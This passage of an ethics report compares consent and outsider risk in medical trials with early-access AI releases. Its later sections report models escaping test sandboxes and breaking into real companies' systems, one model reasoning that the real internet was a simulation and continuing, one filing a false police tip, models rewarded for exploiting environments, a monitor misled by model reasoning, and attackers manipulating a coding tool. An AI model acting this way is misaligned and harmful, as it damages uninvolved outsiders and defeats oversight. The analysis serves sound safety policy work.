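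Thalidomide's US system, which began in 1998 with similar rules, has a much better record. About 124,000 patients had registered by the end of 2004, with fewer than ten confirmed pregnancies among them. However, only about 6,000 of those patients could become pregnant, so the low number is due in large part to who needed the drug.

Nearly 3 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses is well above zero, and isotretinoin mostly treats a disease that does not kill. Medicine accepts this risk partly because the patient whose pregnancy is at risk is also the person who consents, receives the warnings and decides what to do if she becomes pregnant. The Zika panel relied on similar reasoning when it suggested enrolling only women. But this reasoning does not fully answer the objection on behalf of a child born with disabilities. Medicine appears to tolerate more risk to others when a drug treats a patient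 than when researchers infect a volunteer.

### When is a risk to outsiders acceptable?

Four factors explain most of the differences between these cases: the size of the risk, how well people understand the ways it could reach others, whether anyone can contain it, and the social value of taking it.

| Case | Size of risk to outsiders | Knowledge of its routes | Containment | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
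| Malaria challenge trial | Near zero | Good | Isolation until tests are negative | Better vaccines and drugs for a major killer |
| Zika trial proposed in 2016 | Unknown, with severe harm to fetuses | Poor | Two weeks' confinement, perhaps far too short | Unclear while field trials continued |
| Trial of weakened tuberculosis | Perhaps 2 to 6 in a million for the whole trial | Good, but infection can reappear years later | Treatment and long follow-up | Possibly hundreds of thousands of lives |
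| Pig organ transplant | Unknown, with a small chance of an epidemic | Partial | Screened animals and lifelong monitoring | A longer life for the patient and perhaps an end to organ shortages |
| Isotretinoin | About 3 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses | Very good | Registration, testing and limited supply | Relief from severe acne |

Researchers first need to know how an infection could spread from participants to other people, because the other safeguards depend on this knowledge. Without it, they cannot estimate the risk or know how long to isolate someone. This is why a few facts about transmission changed the case for a Zika trial so much. An AI developer that wanted to apply the near-zero standard would likewise first have to find out how harm could spread beyond its approved users.

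Containment should come next. Even a trial that might save a million lives should not skip a cheap precaution. Rohrig and colleagues endorse Eyal's rule that researchers should always take a measure that protects outsiders substantially, costs little and wrongs nobody else.

The study's social value should then decide whether the remaining risk is worth imposing. A sponsor can easily exaggerate that value, since any study of a terrible disease might conceivably help to end it. The Zika panel set a better test by asking who would use the results and what they would do differently.

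## What can an early AI user consent to?

A volunteer in a Zika trial can accept the risk of infection for herself, but not for a stranger's unborn child. Philosophers explain the difference by treating consent as a waiver of one's own claims. People ordinarily have a claim against others harming them or interfering with their property, and others have a matching duty not to. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), define valid consent as consent that waives a right.

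Suppose a developer warns a bank that a new AI model might damage its network, and the bank accepts the risk and gives the model access. The bank has then waived its complaint about such damage. Customers who lose money as a result still have the same complaint as if the bank had never accepted the risk, because they waived nothing themselves. The bank could also still complain if the developer had knowingly supplied a faulty version, since it did not agree to that.

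Early access usually creates a risk of harm rather than a certain harm, and philosophers disagree about when exposing someone to a risk wrongs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk suggests that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right must often be overridden, because otherwise nobody could drive a car. One reason for overriding it is that drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being allowed to drive.

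A risk that is tiny for each person can still be likely to harm someone if enough people are exposed to it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) discusses a case in which someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The river is safer for each individual, but there is nearly a two in three chance that somebody gets hurt. A model that can attack widely used software is more like the river because it puts many people at risk, and a bank that agrees to use it waives only its own claim against that risk.

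### The elements of valid consent

A common view in bioethics is that consent is valid only if the person has been told the relevant facts, understands them, agrees voluntarily and has the mental capacity to decide. Research participants can also withdraw. Each of these conditions raises a different problem for AI.

Dougherty argues that a signature is worthless if someone gave it only because the other side failed to disclose what it should have. In one of his examples, a physician does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the patient signs a form he would otherwise have refused to sign. An AI developer would be in the physician's position if it had seen a model delete files during testing and did not tell a customer who would otherwise have declined.

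But developers may not know what a new model can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most ethicists accept that people can give informed consent even when nobody knows a treatment's side effects, if the only reason is that the science is at an early stage. That excuse only partly applies to AI developers, because they choose how long to test a model before offering it. If outside testers had less than a week to test the model, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer should tell early users.

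Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Custom would be a poor standard for AI, since a handful of developers would in effect decide how much they had to tell their own customers. A better standard would be what a reasonable user in the same line of work would want to know, because hospitals and software companies need to hear about different failures.

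Telling people about a risk does not ensure that they understand it. Trial participants often misread statistics or don't realise they may get a placebo. Some philosophers think consent is still valid if researchers took reasonable steps to explain. Dougherty argues that it can fail even when researchers did all they could, if the person was too poorly informed to choose. A strict rule that participants must understand every serious risk would invalidate a great deal of medical research. It could also be self-defeating, because a form that lists all those risks may be too long to understand.

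Another view is that people can validly consent if they know how little they understand and decide to go ahead anyway. This view suits AI because developers cannot always explain why a model behaves as it does. A user who is told this plainly is better informed than one who is confidently given an incomplete list of risks.

Firms may feel forced to join an early access programme because their rivals have. This is closer to a "no choice" situation, in which every alternative is bad, than to coercion. Coercion in the usual philosophical sense requires a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug also has no good alternative, and nobody thinks doctors should therefore withhold the drug. On one account, consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes away options, as a robber's demand does. On that account,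 a bank under pressure from its rivals can still consent to a developer's offer of a useful tool, because the offer gives it another option.

That account is too generous to a developer whose own products have increased the danger. If a developer's public model helps attackers, and the developer then offers threatened firms a stronger model for defence, it has partly caused the firms' need for that model. Medical ethics suggests offering the benefit without requiring participation. A poor patient can choose more freely whether to join a risky trial if researchers also offer the life-saving drug to people who decline. Similarly, a software maintainer who can get a free scan without joining a programme is freer to refuse direct access to the model.

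Dependence can also create pressure to consent, even without a threat. A patient whose doctor invites them into a study may worry that refusing will affect their care. A company that relies on a developer for its everyday AI tools might have the same worry about declining a preview, so the developer should promise in writing that refusal will not affect existing services.

The capacity to consent is rarely in doubt when the early user is a bank's head of security, but a product can itself weaken a user's judgement. Dougherty describes a physician who gives a patient a sedative, which makes the patient less concerned about risk and more willing to agree to an operation. Trust in a chatbot could have a similar effect on a user's decision to keep using it. The developer should therefore ask for renewed consent on a plain form rather than through the chatbot.

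Closing an account ends an early user's access, but it does not erase what the user has learned about software flaws or recall an email that an agent has sent. The developer may also keep using the user's feedback. OpenAI's 2024 terms for safety researchers did not require feedback, but let the company use any it received without restriction. Users should learn before they join which consequences will last after they leave.

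### When an organisation signs for other people

Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, anyone who signs for an organisation states that they have legal authority to bind it. Their signature binds the organisation, but it does not allow them to waive claims that belong to its staff or customers. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, a customer's end users may also put material into the system, and the customer owns that material as between itself and OpenAI. An employee's draft complaint or a client's tax return can therefore enter a model under an agreement that neither the employee nor the client has seen.

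An organisation can accept risks to its own money, software and reputation. Its employees are less able to consent freely, because their employer may tell them to use the model and they may fear for their jobs if they refuse. At a minimum, the employer should tell staff that it is testing a risky system and let them keep personnel and health matters out of the system.

Asking each of a bank's customers for consent would do little to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about studies of anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients can assess that risk, so technical and legal safeguards are more useful than asking millions of people for consent. A bank should prevent the model from accessing customer data where it can, and should remain answerable to customers for their losses.

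### Mistaking a test for a finished product

Some people who join a medical trial think its purpose is to treat them. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) traces the name for this mistake, the "therapeutic misconception", to a 1982 report on interviews with psychiatric patients. Participants who make this mistake tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks.

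An early AI user can similarly mistake a risky preview for a finished product. An archived copy of OpenAI's *Service Terms* describes beta services as offered "as-is" for testing and evaluation, and says the company may use customers' content to improve them. But a customer who skips the terms sees a login page and a bill, as with any other software. People do not normally expect to pay to be test subjects, and Glasswing's members were to pay for the model once their credits ran out.

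The comparison is imperfect because a preview can be both a test and a useful service. Users therefore need to know which parts of the product are still being tested and what the developer hopes to learn.

People can also understand that they are in a test but misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) calls this "therapeutic misestimation", a term from Horng and Grady. Horng and Grady think its importance depends on the size of the error and the person's circumstances. A violinist who badly underestimates a drug's chance of damaging the nerves in their fingertips has made a very serious mistake. Underestimating the chance that a model will delete files could be disastrous for a hospital without good backups, but would hardly matter to a firm running the model on a copy of its network.

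A clearer explanation can reduce people's misconceptions about a trial. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) describes an experiment with hypothetical trials, in which 74 people received an explanation that reframed the trial as science and 80 did not. Those who received it had an average misconception score of 24.9, compared with 30.9 for the others. In the first group, 52% were willing to take part, compared with 56% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI developers could probably be frank about testing without losing many users, although people may respond differently when the choice is real.

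### An experiment in hidden persuasion

Consent has more force when users themselves bear most of the risk, as they do with a chatbot designed to change people's opinions. Researchers have measured what such a chatbot can do over several weeks of ordinary use.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

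- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

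The hidden campaign had little effect. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could have been due to chance.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% still never encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

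Users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it in future. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the experiment. Asking the chatbot about its instructions would not have helped much, because its default model, DeepSeek V3.2, did not reveal them in the researchers' tests.

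Velez and colleagues warn that they deliberately kept their instruction restrained, and that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Ordinary models already persuade people effectively when they argue openly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

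### Consenting to persuasion

The researchers told participants in the eight-week experiment how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might be exposed to persuasive information, and the participants gave informed consent. Telling them the topic or the hidden instruction would probably have spoiled the experiment. Many psychology studies withhold their purpose for this reason, and some ethicists accept the practice. The small effect makes withholding these details easier to defend in hindsight, though nobody knew how large the effect would be when participants signed.

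A company selling a persuasive chatbot should disclose in its consent form which views the chatbot will promote, who chose them, and whether it will argue for them without telling the user. The company should also give the size of the effect in terms people can use, for instance that one open conversation moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points in a test. Users should be able to exclude subjects such as voting or medical treatment.

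If a research preview depends on concealment, the developer could ask users to accept hidden persuasion on one of several listed subjects, and show them every relevant passage afterwards. This is weaker than ordinary consent because users don't know exactly what they are agreeing to, but they can still refuse to take part.

Disclosure will not necessarily make people harder to persuade. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. In the eight-week experiment, too, the open conversation had by far the larger effect, even though people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But people who know a chatbot's aim can decide whether to talk to it.

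Even here, consent does not cover everyone affected. Voters may agree to let a chatbot argue with them, but the election result also affects citizens who did not agree. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close race.

### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots as friends or romantic partners. The main dangers, such as becoming dependent on the chatbot or neglecting other people, fall first on the user, so an informed adult has a strong claim to decide whether to accept them.

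People may not be able to judge a relationship with a chatbot before they have had one. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it radically changes what someone knows or values. A person might sign up for occasional company and, six months later, prefer the chatbot to their friends and feel content with that. It is not obvious whether the earlier or the later preference should count for more.

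Users' trust in a chatbot can grow within weeks. In the persuasion experiment, participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before the hidden arguments about basic income began. The increase was small, and the researchers were paying people to complete tasks with the chatbot, but a companion designed to be likeable could plausibly have a larger effect. A developer could limit the first agreement to a month, then show users how much time they had spent with the chatbot and ask them to decide again.

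Losing an AI companion can also hurt. OpenAI reserves the right to end beta services, and losing most software is only inconvenient. Users of an experimental companion should know before they start that it may change or disappear, and the developer should promise them reasonable notice.

### Personal agents and the people in the inbox

A personal agent acts through the user's accounts, for example by sending email or paying bills. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes in companies' terms, users of OpenAI's Dots agents must give them clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do. Users are also liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf.

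Consent can justify much of the risk here, because users choose which accounts to connect and risk their own money. But they can monitor an agent well only if they know how it tends to fail. For example, a stranger might hide instructions in an email, hoping the agent will follow them. On Dougherty's principle, a developer that knew of such a weakness and did not disclose it could not defend itself by pointing to the user's choice.

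Users who give an AI agent access to their inbox also expose messages from people who haven't agreed to this. A friend may have written about an illness, or a client may have sent a confidential contract. Users can reasonably let software sort their mail, as spam filters have long done, but they cannot consent on the friend's behalf to an agent telling someone else about the illness.

Asking every correspondent for permission would be impractical. A better protection would be to build the agent so that it asks the user before forwarding or quoting another person's message. The developer should also delete such messages once the agent no longer needs them.

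### Children and teenagers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) set a minimum age of 13 and required users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. A parent's permission differs from consent because the parent is accepting a risk to somebody else. This permission is supposed to protect the child, but it can do so only if the parent understands the product and doesn't, for example, mistake a companion chatbot for a homework tool.

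Parents cannot easily supervise a teenager's private conversations with an AI without intruding on them, and teenagers may be less able than adults to recognise dependence or manipulation. Developers should therefore test risky AI companions and persuasive systems on adults first, although a companion that proves safe for adults might still harm a 14-year-old.

### A consent document for early AI users

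Some previews don't need a long consent form. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the need for robust consent rises with the risk and impact of what someone is agreeing to, and with the other party's conflicts of interest. A new spelling checker therefore requires very little, while an agent that can spend money requires much more, particularly when the company explaining the risks also profits from the sale.

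Medical disclosure covers the nature and purpose of a treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. A disclosure document for early AI users needs to cover these and several other items. The entries below are invented examples for an AI agent that pays household bills.

| Subject | What the developer should state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is on trial and what the developer wants to learn | "We are testing whether the agent can pay bills without mistakes." |
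| Known risks | Failures seen in testing, with their frequency | "It paid the wrong company in 4 of 1,000 tests." |
| Unknown risks | Tests that are missing or unfinished | "Nobody has used it for longer than six weeks." |
| Benefits and alternatives | The likely gain and any safer way to get it | "Our standard version prepares payments for you to approve." |
| Aims | Any view or product that the system promotes | "It has no instructions to favour any company." |
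| Data | Who can see the user's information, and for how long | "Staff may read flagged activity. We delete records after 30 days." |
| Withdrawal | How to stop, and what stopping cannot undo | "You can disconnect it today, but we cannot recall payments." |
| Losses | What the user and the developer will each pay for | "We refund payments above the limit you set." |
| Other people | Whose claims the user's agreement leaves intact | "You cannot consent for people who write to you. The agent will ask before sharing their messages." |
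| Renewal | Changes that require a new agreement | "We will ask again before connecting it to another account." |

An individual should get a version short enough to read in a few minutes, with the technical evidence available separately. The developer could then ask a few questions, such as what the agent can do without approval, and explain again if the answers are wrong. An organisation needs the full evidence and a plain notice for its staff.

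Developers update their models often, and users who receive a new consent form every month will stop reading the forms. A developer should ask for fresh consent only when an update adds a substantial risk, for example by letting the model move money, or when the developer discovers a danger that might have led users to refuse.

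## How do AI harms reach people outside the access group?

Early users can read a consent form before accepting a risk, but people outside the access group don't get that chance. AI can harm them in three ways: an approved user can misuse the capability, an unapproved person can obtain it, or the system itself can act on them. Most public evidence from 2026 concerns systems acting on outsiders, and very little concerns misuse by approved users.

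### Misuse by an approved user

Identity checks cannot rule out that an employee of a vetted security firm will use a model to rob a client, or that a genuine company is secretly working for a hostile government.

The nearest well-documented case involves a product that people could use without special vetting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and stopped. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about thirty targets around the world, none of which had agreed to this. They succeeded in a few cases.

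Vetting might have kept these attackers out. But they had to trick the model into helping them, whereas an approved user whose filters Anthropic has relaxed would have less to get around. A restricted access programme therefore gives a more dangerous tool to fewer people. If vetted users were a hundredth as likely as the public to attack someone, but could each do ten times as much damage, the expected harm per user would be a tenth of the public's. If vetting only halved the chance of an attack, the expected harm per user would be five times the public's.

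Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Today's programmes are less than a year old, and an insider's attack can look much like the testing the programme authorises. A clean record so far would therefore be weak evidence that vetting works.

### Access by people nobody approved

Outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that they were a handful of people in a private chat group, including an Anthropic contractor. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

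Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems.

There are no known victims. The Discord group said it was curious, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that its members used the model for "building simple websites". That was fortunate, because for two weeks little except their own restraint kept them from using the model to attack vulnerable software. None of the software's owners had agreed to let strangers have the model. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, did not have access at the time.

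David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people inside the approved companies could probably use the model. He also concluded that China must already have it, but this is only a guess.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outside evaluators use a model, including accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The paper, which Google supported, recommends giving each person only the access their task requires, for a limited time. Both precautions would suit early users too, although a time limit does little against someone who gets in on the first day.

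### Systems that act on outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solution to a hacking exercise. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and a user of another service. None of these people or companies had volunteered for a test.

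OpenAI missed chances to prevent the breach. An internal team had seen AI agents using the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Staff who followed up on the alert found more suspicious activity but decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment to get round broken tools.

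Other developers then found similar cases. Meta said one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported the same of Google's model. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth among records the first search had missed.

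All four happened during exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | Outsiders affected | Known harm | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | The model reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
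| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems, including a security company's scanner | The systems ran malicious software, and the model used stolen credentials to enter the security company's database | It kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| An internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model broke into the company's web application | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
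| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | The model broke into their systems | It went on to attack after it was unable to abort its task |

None of the affected organisations had consented, and most could not have known there was anything to consent to. In July, Anthropic tried to contact the organisations from the first three incidents. It reached only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

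Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, and now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned that the setting must be fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

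Researchers re-ran the exercise from various points, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

These were tests, so no early user was involved. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and it found that the filters on the public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Neither point offers much reassurance about members of the Cyber Verification Program's higher tiers, because they do tell Claude to attack things, with permission, and they join to have some of those filters relaxed.

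Better monitoring could protect outsiders even when filters are relaxed. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real.

A model can misuse internet access it was given deliberately, as well as a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

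### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Models can also affect outsiders without advanced hacking. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, some involving US federal, state and local government websites. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token.

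One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not a restricted model. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the police tip form, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade it to create accounts, enter personal data or buy things, but did not forbid submitting forms.

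Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the tip never reached detectives because the site filtered it out as spam. If it had reached them, it could have wasted their time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the impact of all these cases minimal, but turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

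The outsiders' own defences limited the damage here, as they had with Mythos 5's malicious software, which the public software library's security systems removed after about an hour. A developer that relies on such luck passes part of the burden of containment to people who never agreed to take it on.

### How the chance of a leak grows

The larger an access group is, the more likely it is that at least one account will be compromised. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* accounts stay safe for a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

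| Accounts | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Expected number of compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

To keep the yearly chance that any account is compromised below 1%, a programme with 500 accounts would need to reduce the risk per account to about 1 in 50,000. With 10,000 accounts, it would need about 1 in a million.

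The 0.1% is an invented figure, and real accounts would differ in their risk. Adding 50 careless users, each with a 2% chance of compromise, to the group of 500 would raise the total chance of a compromise from 39% to 78%. Attackers will also look for the weakest accounts, and they will try harder when the model is more valuable.

Accounts are not independent either. If all 500 relied on one login service, and the only danger was a 0.1% chance a year of that service failing, the chance of any compromise would be just 0.1% a year, but a failure would expose all 500 accounts at once. The expected number of compromised accounts would be 0.5 a year, the same as before. Judging this arrangement by the chance of "at least one" leak would therefore make it look far safer than it is.

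Counting accounts also misses some routes to access. An organisation's account may serve dozens of employees. The group that reached Mythos Preview did so through a supplier's systems, so a count of Project Glasswing's members would not have included that risk.

However, a compromise need not hurt anyone. The damage depends on what the intruder wants, how long the access lasts and how much the model adds to the tools the intruder already has. A developer that closes a stolen account within an hour has a much smaller problem than one that takes two weeks.

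### Is a dangerous capability like an infection?

The near-zero standard comes from trials in which volunteers might infect bystanders. Whether it suits AI depends partly on how similar the hazards are, and AI is harder to contain than an infection in several respects.

**People try to get the capability.** Criminals and governments want models that find software flaws, and they can study a programme's defences and try again after a failure. A past leak rate is therefore a poor guide to the future. Challenge trials differ because hardly anyone wants to catch the flu from a volunteer, and the virus does not change its route in response to containment measures.

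In infection trials, researchers can use a weakened strain, and people who recover often gain some immunity. But if someone steals an AI model's weights, every copy works as well as the original. The closest equivalent to immunity is a software patch, which protects only the systems that install it and only against the flaw it fixes.

Volunteers in the UK's COVID-19 study could leave once their swabs showed little enough virus. No similar test can show that a former user of an AI model no longer poses a risk to others, because what they learned about an unpatched flaw remains useful until the software's owner fixes it.

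**The victims of AI harms may be far away.** A respiratory infection passes first to people near the volunteer, whom researchers can often identify and warn. When Mythos 5 published its software, it had no information about the security company it later broke into. A developer could not have asked that company for consent or told it what warning signs to watch for.

**Many people can suffer at once.** A flaw in a widely used program exists on every computer that runs it, so one attack can reach them all within hours. Infections can also cause enormous harm, as COVID-19 did, but researchers who run infection trials usually choose a disease that is already circulating or that they can treat. AI developers, however, often learn how dangerous a new model is only after building it.

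### What hosted access can do that medicine cannot

The best argument against this gloomy comparison is that a developer can keep the model on its own servers, where it can record every request and end anyone's access immediately. Doctors cannot simply stop a virus in a volunteer who has gone home, or identify everyone that volunteer has met.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how useful records can be. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. An epidemiologist could not reconstruct an outbreak this thoroughly. However, the search depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

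Records help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI received an alert weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the test continue. Anthropic had the transcripts of its January incident all along. Customers with exemptions from data retention leave fewer records to search. A developer also cannot revoke access to stolen weights.

Quarantine protects people even when nobody knows whether a volunteer is infectious, whereas revoking access to a model protects them only after someone notices a problem. Running the model on a sealed network from the start is closer to quarantine. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But Anthropic had thought they were isolated, so a developer should have someone independent confirm the isolation before each test and should watch for outside connections while the test runs.

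### Which AI releases could meet the near-zero standard?

A small trial could plausibly meet the standard if it ran on sealed copies of users' own networks, was limited to old software with patched flaws, and the developer also protected the accounts and the model's weights.

A managed service could also come close. If the developer's own staff scanned a hospital's software and sent back only the repairs, the hospital could not misuse the model or lose its login. The staff could still do either, but a few supervised people are easier to protect than hundreds of accounts. The list of flaws would still need protection until the hospital had installed the repairs.

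Chatbots that can only talk might qualify if they have no dangerous expertise and mainly put the user at risk, as with many companion chatbots. Agents that act on the live web probably could not keep the chance of bothering outsiders near zero, as the false police tip suggests. Most of those harms would be minor, however, and a sensible standard would require fewer precautions against a mistaken form submission than against a Zika infection.

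Giving hundreds of organisations a model that can write working attacks, and letting them use it on networks connected to the internet, does not meet the standard today. Even proving that each account's yearly chance of compromise is as low as 1 in 50,000 would be very hard, and that figure would cover only stolen access. Releasing the model's weights would fall even further short, because nobody could withdraw them.

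### Zero risk or the risk of the alternatives?

A developer might reply that outsiders already face attackers with other tools, so its model should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this as "harmful capability uplift". Researchers would compare people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The uplift, *U*, is people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it.

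Suppose testers break into 10 of 100 practice networks using ordinary tools, and 30 when they also use the AI. *U* is then 30 divided by 10, or 3. A value of 1 means the AI adds nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without the AI, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that requires the closest scrutiny.

The ratio alone can mislead, because an increase from 1 network to 3 also gives a *U* of 3 but means far fewer extra victims. Practice tasks may also predict real attacks poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have problems such as too few participants or no control group. Developers that defend a release by saying it adds little risk therefore often lack good evidence for that claim.

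Uplift also depends on what else is available, including rivals' models, so a leak of the same model can matter less a few months later. But if each of ten successive releases raised attackers' success rate by 10% over the previous one, every developer could say that its own contribution was small, even though attackers would succeed about 2.6 times as often as at the start. Regulators or developers could detect this cumulative increase by comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with current tools.

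Tests should pose almost no risk to outsiders. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's exercise that could justify the intrusion, and OpenAI could have learned what it wanted without involving any outsider. The existence of other hackers does not excuse a developer for adding an avoidable attack.

A release meant for defence is different because withholding the model can also leave people exposed to attacks it could have helped prevent. The developer should therefore compare the risks of its plan with those of the realistic alternatives, and still remove any risk to outsiders that it easily can. If a single leak could kill large numbers of people, the near-zero standard should apply whatever the result of the comparison, because a mistake could not be undone.

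The alternatives should include narrower releases as well as no release. In April, for example, Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview to itself and had its own staff scan the most important software. Fewer people would have had access to the model, but Anthropic's staff would probably have scanned much less software than Glasswing's members could.

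## What must early users report, and what can the data show?

A developer can compare the risks of different releases only if it learns what goes wrong in each. In US drug trials, federal rules specify who must report a bad reaction, to whom and how quickly. Early-access AI programmes depend more on the developer's own monitoring and on what users choose to report.

### Reporting harm in drug trials

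If a patient in a trial develops liver failure, the doctor who runs the trial at that hospital, called an investigator, tells the sponsor, usually the drug company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* (IND means "investigational new drug") then requires the sponsor to decide whether the event was serious and unexpected, and whether there is evidence that the drug caused it. Serious events include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the sponsor's brochure for investigators does not list it, or lists only something milder.

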